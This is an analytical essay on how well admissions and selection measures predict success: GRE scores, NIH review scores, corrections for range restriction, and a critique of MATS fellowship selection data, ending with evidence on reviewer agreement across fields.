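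In *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) used a model without the tiers. The physics score again fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). But they measured each student's score against the average for the student's own programme, and each programme had selected its own students, so the compensating selection was still there.

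They also argued that range restriction was no concern for the physics test and only a minor one for mathematics. On the physics test, the middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points, compared with 49 among everyone who took the GRE intending to study physics. The corresponding figures for mathematics were 10 and 22, so the restriction there seems more than minor. Even the physics figures are weak evidence, because compensating selection can greatly weaken a correlation while leaving most of the spread in place. In the second row of the table above, for example, the admitted group's standard deviation is 76% of the applicants'.

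Small (2020) objected in *The usefulness of GRE scores* that a yes-or-no outcome discards information. The loss is modest by comparison. If 60% of students finish, a predictor that correlates 0.30 with an underlying scale of success correlates about 0.24 with finishing.

Miller and colleagues also argue against minimum scores, and that argument holds despite these criticisms. About a quarter of physics programmes published a minimum score of around 700 on the physics test. Women made up 20% of US test takers but only 11% of those who scored above 700. Even if a test has a validity of 0.30, a low score is a poor reason to reject someone without reading the rest of their application.

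Moneta-Koehler and colleagues at Vanderbilt had records on 683 students who started between 2003 and 2011, with complete admissions data for 495. GRE scores did not predict which students would finish, how long they would take, or how many first-author papers they would publish. The scores did predict first-semester grades, which were 0.29 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation on the mathematics test.

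Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, object that we can learn nothing about people with low scores from studies like this one, because selective programmes admit hardly any. Vanderbilt's students scored roughly 100 points above the national average on each test, and Moneta-Koehler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The analysis of papers also covered only 271 graduates. With a sample that size, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.12 to 0.12, so the data could not distinguish a useless test from one whose validity of 0.30 had shrunk to 0.07 among admitted students.

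Range restriction doesn't explain everything, however, because the same students' scores still predicted their grades despite being narrowed by the same selection. Most likely, the GRE predicts coursework better than research. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) describes a similar pattern across the sciences, where GRE scores have repeatedly predicted graduate grades better than degree completion.

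Vanderbilt also came closer to a proper test when a separate committee for a diversity programme admitted 32 students from 2007 to 2011 on letters, personal statements and interviews. The committee essentially ignored their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, followed the 28 who finished a PhD. These graduates had a median of two first-author papers, the same as students admitted in the usual way.

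Sealy and colleagues concluded that their data could rule out even mild relationships between scores and outcomes, but a sample of 28 people is too small to support that. A mathematics score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more first-author papers, with a confidence interval from 5% fewer to 40% more. The study better supports the conclusion that a committee with good letters and interviews can find low scorers who do well. Selecting people without the test avoids restricting the range of scores, but measuring the test's validity would require a far larger group selected this way.

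The largest dataset, covering 157,924 students in 1,672 programmes, comes from *The GRE as a predictor of persistence to a PhD* by Bridgeman, Olivera-Aguilar and Holtzman, which was funded by the company that produces the GRE. Within programmes, students with higher verbal scores were more likely to be enrolled four years after taking the test but, oddly, students with higher mathematics scores were less likely to be. In the physical sciences, 75% of students in the lowest quarter of mathematics scores were still enrolled, compared with 50% of those in the highest quarter.

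Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that strong mathematicians leave for well-paid jobs. Compensating selection could also produce a negative relationship, if committees admitted people with outstanding mathematics scores who were weaker in other ways. But one would then expect it to be strongest at the most selective institutions, and Bridgeman and colleagues found much the same pattern at more and less selective ones. Some of those who left may also have wanted only a master's degree. (This seems especially likely for international students, although the relationship stayed negative after controlling for them.)

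Feldon and Litson (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, pooled 1,744 results from 208 studies. On average, the GRE accounted for 2.25% of the variation in outcomes (a correlation of 0.15) and 4% of the variation in overall grades (a correlation of 0.20). Most of the results, 61.6%, were not statistically significant, but a weak real relationship would produce roughly that share in small samples. If the true correlation were 0.15 and every study had 100 students, about two thirds of the results would not be significant.

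Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001) reached a much more favourable verdict on the GRE in an earlier meta-analysis, largely because they corrected the correlations. The raw correlation between the mathematics score and faculty ratings of students was 0.25, and correcting for range restriction and noise in the ratings raised it to 0.47. Much of the disagreement about the GRE is therefore over how far to trust a correction of that size.

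### Review scores for research grants

Grant funding is a simpler example because NIH funds applications largely in order of their review scores, which is close to the situation Case II describes. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, linked more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 to the papers, citations and patents that resulted. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's institution and earlier publications and grants.

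In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20%, because success rates had fallen so far that NIH was often choosing within that group. Among these grants, the scores were poor at separating the more productive from the less productive.

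Both results can be right. If the scores have a validity of 0.30 among all applications, an application from the top-scoring fifth would turn out better than one from the other four fifths about 65% of the time. But an application from the top-scoring tenth would turn out better than one from the second tenth only 56% of the time. Reviewers with that much skill would be worth having if NIH could fund one application in five, and would help much less in choosing between the top two tenths.

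Neither analysis measures how well reviewers predict output across all applications, because applications that NIH rejected have no grant output to count. Fang and colleagues' result shows that a funder shouldn't put much trust in small differences near the top, but it doesn't show that reviewers fail to spot weak proposals.

### How large the correction should be

Personnel psychologists agree that range restriction exists but disagree about how much to correct for it. The lower validities that Sackett and colleagues published in 2022 came mostly from removing corrections that earlier researchers had made. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) sets out the reasoning for removing them and disputes it.

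About 80% of the studies in the older meta-analyses were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people already in the job and compared their scores with their current ratings. The employer had usually hired those people on some other basis, so any loss of spread in the test scores was indirect. Earlier researchers had nevertheless taken figures for this loss from studies of real applicants, where it can be large, and applied them to every study. Sackett and colleagues recommended against correcting concurrent studies for lost spread unless there is credible information about the spread of applicants' scores.

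Hiring narrows the spread of test scores more when the test closely resembles whatever the employer used to hire. Suppose an employer takes the top 30% of applicants based on its overall impression of them. If that impression correlates at 0.5 with a test that researchers give later, the standard deviation of the employees' scores will be 90% of the applicants'. If the correlation is 0.9, it will be only 64%. Sackett and colleagues considered correlations that high implausible.

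Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reply that a correlation of 0.9 is not implausible and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not unusual. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues used a correction method that understated the restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le add that the ratio averages around 0.90 for personality measures but around 0.70 for ability tests, so a policy of never correcting ignores the fact that ability scores are more restricted. Case II corrects an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.28 when the ratio is 0.90 and to 0.35 when it is 0.70.

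Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, explains how employers could narrow the range of ability among the people they hire without testing it. They select on education and interviews, both of which are related to ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. This is plausible, but it shows only that some range restriction exists, which Sackett and colleagues don't deny.

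Better evidence comes from older meta-analyses that found about the same validity in concurrent studies as in studies that tested people before hiring them. Oh, Mendoza and Le take this to mean that the two designs involve similar restriction, in which case the borrowed figures would be roughly right. The inference isn't conclusive, because the designs differ in other ways that could offset a difference in restriction. For example, applicants try harder on a test than employees who have nothing to gain from it.

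To settle how much to correct for range restriction, we would need the spread of scores among the original applicants, which a concurrent study can't provide. The researchers Oh, Mendoza and Le would estimate that spread from national data on applicants, then reduce it by about 10% because applicants for any one job vary less than applicants in general. Sackett and colleagues are sceptical of that approach too. They have a good case against borrowing a large correction from a different kind of study, but assuming no restriction is also a guess, and it can only make the estimate too low. Their validity of 0.31 for ability tests is therefore best read as a cautious estimate, and the true figure is probably between that and the older 0.51.

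### Telling a useless test from a restricted one

Unlike these psychologists, a fellowship can keep every applicant's scores and calculate exactly how much narrower the spread is among its fellows. That is enough for the Case II correction if the fellowship selected on the test alone. In the compensating example, however, an analyst who knew the spread perfectly would still have estimated a validity of 0.09 instead of 0.30.

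A record of the selection rule solves the problem in that example. If the programme kept scores for both qualities, an analyst can put both into one regression, which compares fellows who were equally strong on the second quality. This recovers the 0.30 for each quality, even though it uses only the people who got in, because the two scores together fully determine who was admitted. The method fails if selectors also relied on something they didn't write down, such as a phone call to a colleague. Selection in stages is harder to correct for, since each stage restricts the group that reaches the next. Large fellowships often select this way, and Oh, Mendoza and Le note that the standard corrections don't directly apply to such systems.

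If nobody recorded the selection rule, the analyst needs outcomes for people the programme rejected, like those Grove and Wu gathered in economics. But a place on the programme can itself help someone's career, so if high scorers are more likely to get one, the test will seem to predict success better than it does.

Admitting some people regardless of their scores avoids both problems. Miller and colleagues opposed a randomised trial of GRE-based admissions, partly because they expected only some programmes to volunteer. That would limit how widely the results applied, but it would not bias the comparison between students within participating programmes.

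Most fellowships have too few people for these analyses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need outcomes for about 85 randomly admitted applicants. If the programme admits the top 10% on the test alone, the correlation among fellows is 0.13, and the analyst would need about 475 of them. If the programme lets a second quality make up for a low test score but records only the test scores, the analyst would need about 1,500 fellows, or nearly 14 cohorts of 110. If it also recorded the second quality, a regression on both would need about 250 fellows, a total the programme could reach in its third cohort.

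## What MATS's records show about its own selection

MATS keeps its applicants' scores and asks mentors to rate their fellows, so it can partly check how well it selects. An analysis of those records, dated 10 May 2026, consists of 31 short reports on cohorts 6 to 10 (cohort 10 is summer 2026). The reports list no author, but they probably came from MATS's Program Team or someone working with it, because whoever produced them had access to individual applicants' records and that team is responsible for choosing fellows and measuring impact. An AI agent may have done much of the work, since the reports mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent uses for instructions.

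The reports contain no sign that MATS has formally endorsed their conclusions. Several conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

### How selection worked in summer 2026

In earlier cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants, but in summer 2026 MATS first reviewed them all centrally. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and picked research tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed this screen.

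In the second stage, a language model marked each application against written criteria. On the empirical track, which 1,683 people had chosen, MATS combined the marks into a composite score from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical execution mark was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that MATS adjusted the research mark for how relevant the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. It gave the full mark for directly relevant experience, but multiplied the mark by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and by 0.60 for experience in a distant one. Someone with top marks for research in a distant field therefore lost 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 points available for soft skills.

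The second stage removed about 60% of the people who had passed the first. The remaining 804 applied to particular streams, which reviewed them, sometimes with interviews or work tests, and drew up ranked lists. The lists included 189 people in total. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

This is close to what advocates of structured assessment recommend, at least until the last stage.

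### Predicting whom the streams would choose

The composite's AUC for whether any stream ranked an applicant was 0.82 across the whole empirical track, but only 0.68 among the 791 applicants who reached the last stage, according to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. The higher figure is largely circular. Streams could rank only the people who reached them, and the composite did a lot to decide who those people were. Even if the streams had then drawn names from a hat, the composite would have had an AUC of roughly 0.68 in the whole pool. (That this equals the last-stage figure is a coincidence.)

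The last-stage AUC is a fairer test, and it shows that the composite agreed moderately well with the streams' decisions. That doesn't show that either was right, because the streams and the language model judged much the same applications and could have made the same mistakes. The agreement was also weaker for individual streams. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* puts the median correlation between the composite and a stream's ranking at about 0.20, with some streams above 0.5 and others below zero.

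MATS is most confident that the composite score works as a gate, especially for removing people with low scores. Its evidence is *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which divides 575 last-stage applicants into tenths by composite score and concludes that people in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked". But the share that a stream ranked, from the lowest tenth to the highest, was 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38%.

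These figures trend upward, but they show no percentile below which applicants can safely be ruled out. The analysis suggests a cut-off between the 30th and 40th percentiles, on the expectation that this would exclude nobody with a real chance, but it would have excluded 32 or 33 of the 130 people whom streams ranked. A fall from 30% to 2% between neighbouring tenths is also hard to explain by chance, so the percentiles may mix people who reached the last stage by different routes. The reports give three different counts of the empirical applicants who reached that stage (791, 638 and 575), apparently because they define the group differently.

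MATS advanced some applicants who missed its composite cut, which gives a small test of whether the cut rejects the right people. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 such applicants, who had coding scores in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of them. MATS also advanced 118 people because the language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream, excluding a few who had a separate selection process, and streams ranked 13 of those. Across both groups, streams ranked 14%, compared with 19% for the last stage as a whole. MATS picked these people for some visible strength, so the rest of the rejected pool would probably have done worse. Still, if the cut rejects people with a 14% chance of being ranked and admits people with a 19% chance, it doesn't separate them very sharply.

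The same report concludes that letting in the 14 strong coders "added clear value", because streams ranked none of the 14 normally advanced applicants with the lowest composites. But those applicants had an average composite of 0.06, compared with 2.55 for the coders, and were presumably applying mainly to other tracks. At the ordinary success rate of 19%, five or more of 14 people would succeed by chance about one time in ten.

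MATS would probably gain little by changing the composite's weights. Weights fitted to the streams' decisions gave an AUC of 0.71, against 0.67 for the existing weights in the same sample, and the margins of error overlap heavily. This fits the older finding that precise weights matter little. The fitted weight for machine learning engineering was negative, and MATS raised it to the minimum it allowed. But the fitted weights reflect only whom streams chose, so good engineers might still do better research.

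### A test of research taste

Many empirical streams asked last-stage applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction as a test of research taste. The test was meant to measure this ability directly, though people who trust only first-hand observation think a short test can't capture it. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on 393 people who took the test.

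| Grade | Applicants | Share ranked by a stream | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The test predicted whether a stream ranked the applicant with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 in this group. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test measured something that the composite missed. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* shows that combining them raised the AUC to 0.67. That is close to what one would expect from two unrelated predictors of that strength. The margin of error on the improvement just includes zero.

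A correlation near zero could also mean that the test was mostly noise, but this seems unlikely. According to MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, scores on its two halves correlated at 0.64. The standard formula for lengthening a test turns that into a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole. MATS treats the 0.64 as a sign that one half is redundant, but two halves of a good test ought to agree. Dropping one would reduce the reliability to 0.64. (If the same marker graded both halves of an application, these figures are too high.)

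The test measures something fairly consistently, and streams preferred people who scored higher. It is unknown whether the test measures research taste, and nobody had compared the scores with the quality of anyone's research. Streams mostly passed over the people flagged for misusing AI, despite their high scores, which suggests that the streams knew the results. The AUC therefore partly measures how much weight they gave the test.

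The last row of the table shows a weakness of unsupervised tests. The flagged applicants scored as well as those with the top grade. They were 24 of the 79 people in the two groups combined, and MATS may have missed others.

Policy applicants took a separate writing test, which was worse at distinguishing the applicants whom streams ranked from those they did not. The 16 ranked test takers and the 66 unranked ones had the same average score (3.2) and median (3.5). The accompanying text nevertheless describes the ranked group's scores as visibly higher.

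### The coding test

MATS's best-known result about its own selection concerns a coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well the test scores predicted admission with how well they predicted mentors' later ratings. Each rating is the average of four marks, for skill in the research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

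| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with a coding score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

The report gives no margins of error for the correlations, so the intervals in the table come from the usual approximation. They are wide enough that a true correlation of 0.15 would be compatible with two of the three cohorts. Pooling all three gives a correlation of −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05.

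Selection could also hide a real relationship between coding test scores and fellows' ratings, because the test helped decide who got in and other strengths could make up for a low score. The size of this effect depends on how heavily the test counted, which the AUCs for admission roughly indicate. MATS admitted about one in nine of the people who took the test. If its selection as a whole had a validity of 0.4, and the test had a validity of 0.30 among applicants and counted as heavily as the AUCs imply, scores should still have correlated at about 0.18 with the fellows' ratings. The pooled interval excludes that value.

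The pooled correlation implies that the test's validity among applicants was about 0.03 if MATS's selection as a whole had a validity of 0.3, and about 0.10 if it had a validity of 0.5. The top of the interval implies 0.15 and 0.22. These estimates assume normally distributed scores and a single overall judgement of each applicant, neither of which is quite right. Still, they suggest that selection and small samples can explain the zero or slightly negative correlation, and that the test is not a good predictor of mentors' ratings even after allowing for them. MATS's conclusion still holds, but it rests on less data than "robust finding" suggests. More than a quarter of the rated fellows had no coding score and were left out of the comparison.

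Coding scores had almost no relationship with mentors' marks for carrying out research (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts). But they correlated negatively with marks for commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), a pattern hidden by the average of the four marks. The pooled correlation of about −0.25 is too large to be chance. We would expect this if MATS took some strong programmers who cared less about AI safety and some committed people who programmed less well. It doesn't mean that good programmers in general care less.

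The test's AUCs for admission also need a small downward correction, because MATS recorded a zero for anyone it thought had cheated and is unlikely to have admitted many of them. For summer 2026 MATS switched to its own coding test. At the last stage, the new test's AUC for whether a stream ranked the applicant was 0.61, and adding the test to the composite raised the composite's AUC by only 0.01.

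None of this shows that a fellowship could safely admit people who can't program, because hardly anyone with a very low score got in.

### How much of the ratings an application can predict

All the application data together should predict mentors' ratings better than a coding score alone. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fitted a regression for each cohort, in which the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in those ratings. Its text gives the figure as under 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of them.

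These percentages are too high, because a regression with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. In cohort 7, the features appear to have been the coding score, level of education and three counts of skills (those the applicant was familiar with, had applied or was expert in). Cohorts 8 and 9 added four scores from human reviewers, making nine features. The table shows how much variance the same number of meaningless features would be expected to explain, and how much explained variance remains after the standard adjustment.

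| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variance explained | Expected from meaningless features | Variance explained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

After adjustment, all three cohorts are below 25%, so the claim is true. The cohort 9 result is not statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.1). MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller samples for the same analysis, 37 people for cohort 7 and 58 for cohort 8. If those are correct, the adjusted figure for cohort 8 falls to slightly over 20% and the conclusion does not change.

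MATS concludes that selecting people from applications is "fundamentally noisy". That is fair, but the results are less discouraging than they sound. Explaining 23% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.48, and 12% to one of 0.34. Sackett and colleagues put structured interviews, the best single method in their tables, at 0.42, and they corrected for noise in the ratings, which MATS did not. But weights fitted to one cohort will predict less well in the next. A standard formula puts the expected correlations with the ratings of new fellows chosen in the same way at about 0.40 and 0.23.

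The most encouraging evidence comes from the human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tested these four scores by themselves. They explained 16% of the variance in ratings among 86 fellows in cohort 8 and 18% among 59 fellows in cohort 9. Adjusting for chance fit, which is a smaller correction with only four features, lowers both figures to 12%, a correlation of about 0.35. Both results are statistically significant, and their agreement is valuable because the data are so limited.

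The validity of 0.35 was also measured only among people who had been admitted. In cohort 9, the average of these scores had an AUC of 0.72 for predicting who received an offer, so their validity among all applicants may well be higher. Mentors may have seen the scores, which could have influenced their ratings.

The same report tried to test the automated approach that MATS adopted for summer 2026. A language model sorted the skills in each application from cohorts 8 and 9 into the three levels. The counts explained 5% and 6% of the variance in ratings, or about 1% after adjustment, and adding them to the human reviewers' scores made no real difference. The report notes that this did not test the full composite, which also uses detailed marks for research, engineering and soft skills. There is some evidence for the human scores, but nobody has compared the composite, which now decides who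 reaches the last stage, with any mentor's ratings. The ratings for summer 2026 did not exist when the analysis appeared, because MATS ran that programme from June to August.

References were less informative, at least in the crude form that MATS recorded. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows in cohort 9. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. That gap is on the edge of statistical significance, but it is one of seven comparisons, so it may also be chance. Knowing whether a fellow had a referee in AI safety did not improve predictions based on the four review scores. These results are weak evidence about the value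 of references themselves, since the data included where referees worked but not what they wrote.

### An outside engineering test

In summer 2026, one stream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, gave applicants its own five-hour take-home engineering test. The companies designed it independently of MATS's scoring, so it offers a check on the composite that doesn't depend on anyone's general impression of an applicant. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that among the 87 people who finished the test, engineering test scores correlated at 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test.

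Neither result is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the composite runs from −0.17 to 0.26. The stream also chose who should take the test after looking through all the last-stage applicants on the track, which reduces correlations in the ways already described. So the composite could still predict engineering skill moderately well among applicants in general. A correlation near zero is still disappointing, because 28% of the composite's weight is on software and machine learning engineering.

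The oddest result was that applicants with higher mathematics marks were less likely to score above the median on the engineering test, with an AUC of 0.34 and an interval entirely below 0.5. Perhaps the stream invited some excellent mathematicians who had done little engineering. But the sample was small and mathematics was one of seven predictors, so one odd result could easily arise by chance.

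Even a strong correlation would have had limited value, because nobody yet knew whether the engineering test itself predicts research.

### Publications after the fellowship

Publications are the only outcome in the records that comes after the fellowship and doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application features to predict which fellows would publish at least one paper, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. It calls this a moderate signal but warns that the figures are optimistic, because it tested each model on the same people used to fit it.

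The warning is too mild. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the AUC that pure noise would produce under the same conditions, assuming five features in cohorts 6 and 7 and nine in cohorts 8 and 9.

| Cohort | Fellows analysed | Fellows who had published | Reported AUC | AUC expected from meaningless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
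| 8 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

If some of the features overlap, the chance figures would be a little lower, but there is still no good evidence here that applications predict publication. The report names the reviewers' score for publication record as the strongest single contributor in cohorts 8 and 9. It's plausible that people who have published will publish again, but this model can't be used to establish that because it does no better than noise.

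The samples also seem to leave out the most successful fellows. The analysis groups people by the latest phase they took part in, and apparently counts those who stayed for the extension separately. In cohort 8, that would include the 21 fellows who left after the main programme and exclude the 75 who continued. Those who continued published more often (63% compared with 48%), as expected, since MATS had selected them a second time and paid for several more months of research. Cohort 9 had no such split, but its fellows had had only about six months to publish.

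Most of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025 work in AI safety, but alumni with good news are more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how well MATS selects. Alumni's answers about how MATS helped them bear on how much of their success is due to training. Improved research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and professional connections with 24. The report nevertheless concludes that alumni credit MATS mainly for connections and a stronger CV, and mention new skills less often.

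### What mentors' ratings measure

Most of these conclusions depend on mentors' ratings being a reasonable measure of research performance. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that in each of cohorts 6 to 9, a single overall score captured 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings, which means that ratings of different qualities had an average correlation of roughly 0.5.

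MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of someone influences every rating. It could also be that people who are good at one part of research tend to be good at the others. Telling these explanations apart would require different people to rate different qualities. Calling the ratings "essentially" one factor is also a slight overstatement, and "largely one overall impression" is about right. A second component accounted for 21% to 23% of the variation, and the coding test correlated quite differently with ratings of research and of commitment to the mission, which suggests that mentors distinguish between the two.

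MATS also measures fellows' performance by having reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these scores and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The report treats this as a decline, but differences of that size are well within chance, and the pooled correlation is about 0.13. Correlations between the plan scores and later publication were all between −0.04 and 0.08.

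So two assessments of the same fellows barely agree. Writing a good plan may be a different skill from doing good research, or one of the measures may be mostly noise. MATS prefers the mentors' ratings as the less noisy measure, and mentors have seen more of the work, but the data don't show which is better. Application scores that failed to predict one measure might have predicted the other.

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for cohorts 6 to 9. It finds no clear rise after MATS introduced some central review in cohort 9, and concludes that the quality of the applicants probably limits results more than the method of choosing them.

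The results from cohort 9 contradict this conclusion. That cohort had the highest average, and 40% of its fellows were rated 8 or above, compared with 22% to 33% in the earlier cohorts. (The text gives the range for all four cohorts as 25% to 35%.) The difference between cohorts 8 and 9 is larger than chance would usually produce. It might reflect better selection, different mentors, or a larger pool of applicants.

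Flat ratings would also have shown little. Mentors may judge fellows against one another, which would keep the average near 7 even if the fellows got better. Even if mentors don't do this, raising the validity of selection from 0.3 to 0.4 would lift the average rating by roughly 0.2 points. With about 100 fellows in each cohort, MATS would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that increase.

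More than one person rated some fellows, and the analysis averaged their ratings. MATS could instead compare those ratings to see how much the raters agreed, which would show the most variation in ratings that any application could have predicted.

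## Whether assessors can agree when a field lacks shared standards

The less two mentors agree about the same fellow, the weaker even an excellent predictor of their ratings will look. When the underlying correlation is 1, the standard formula for the effect of noise gives the limit:

highest observable validity = √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose two mentors' ratings correlate at 0.5 and differ only because of random error. Each mentor's ratings then correlate at 0.71, the square root of 0.5, with the quality both are trying to judge. Even a perfect measure of this quality would therefore have a validity of only 0.71 against one mentor's ratings. The human reviewers' scores at MATS had a validity of roughly 0.35, which would be about half of this maximum.

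Averaging several judges' ratings raises the limit, because their random errors tend to cancel. Four mentors like these would have a combined reliability of 0.8, which would raise the highest observable validity to 0.89.

Disagreement about what counts as good work doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose alignment has two schools. In any judge's ratings, 30% of the variation reflects qualities that both schools value, 30% reflects qualities that only the judge's own school values, and 40% is noise. Two judges from the same school then correlate at 0.6, and two from different schools at 0.3. The average rating from ten judges in one school has a high reliability of 0.94, but it correlates at only 0.48 with the other school's average rating after noise is removed from the latter.

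The average score of a panel with five judges from each school correlates at 0.83 with either school's view, so such a panel is a sensible hedge for a programme that doesn't know which school is right. But an applicant whom one school considers brilliant and the other worthless gets a middling score and probably no place, because averaging hides the disagreement. The programme couldn't detect this problem from the panel's reliability, which is 0.88 on the standard formula.

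### Whether established sciences agree more

If a paradigm supplies the standard for judging work, as Kuhn thought, researchers in fields with a paradigm should agree more. In 1972 Lodahl and Gordon surveyed professors and heads in 20 departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science, and asked them to rank seven fields by how far researchers agree on laws, theories and methods. According to Pfeffer's *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993), the respondents largely agreed on the ranking. Social scientists also reported less agreement than physical scientists about what to teach and what to require for a degree.

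A survey like this measures a field's reputation for consensus, but the ranking correlated above 0.8 with a scale built from more objective signs, such as the lengths of dissertation abstracts and prerequisite course chains.

Connections seem to matter more for getting published where consensus is low. Pfeffer, Leong and Strehl found in 1977 that universities with members on a journal's editorial board published more in that journal, and that this link was stronger in fields with less consensus, even after they controlled for university size and quality. Pfeffer takes this to mean that editors without shared standards fall back on personal ties. Editors may also sincerely prefer their colleagues' papers because they share a view of what good research is, which would put outsiders at a disadvantage too.

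These studies don't show that physicists agree about new physics. In 1981 Cole, Cole and Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, half of which had won funding. The proposals were split equally among solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics. They concluded that a different group of equally qualified reviewers would have reversed perhaps 25% to 30% of the decisions. Coin tosses would have reversed 50%, so the reviewers were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

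Stephen Cole, in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, concludes that consensus is low at the research frontier of every science, and not significantly lower in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. Later comparisons mostly support this. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer, with no significant difference between disciplines. But their margin of error leaves room for a moderate difference. If reliability is 0.33 in the social sciences, it could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.46 in the natural sciences.

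Studies of grant applications have produced conflicting results on whether reviewers agree more in the humanities or in the sciences. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found higher inter-rater reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. The review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences. But Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used data from four Norwegian funders and found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences. The difference between the two was about 13% of the average disagreement.

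These results can partly be reconciled. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how many points apart reviewers were, while reliability also depends on how much the applications differ. Reviewers at one of the Norwegian funders disagreed the least of the four funders' reviewers but also had the lowest reliability (0.18), because they gave most applications similar scores.

The lack of a paradigm may lower agreement about new work a little, but that agreement is low in every field. Fields differ more clearly in how much their researchers agree about established knowledge. A physics department can test applicants on mechanics and electromagnetism, and almost all physicists would accept the marking scheme. Alignment has no such core, so selectors have to rely more on judgements about new research, which are unreliable even in physics.

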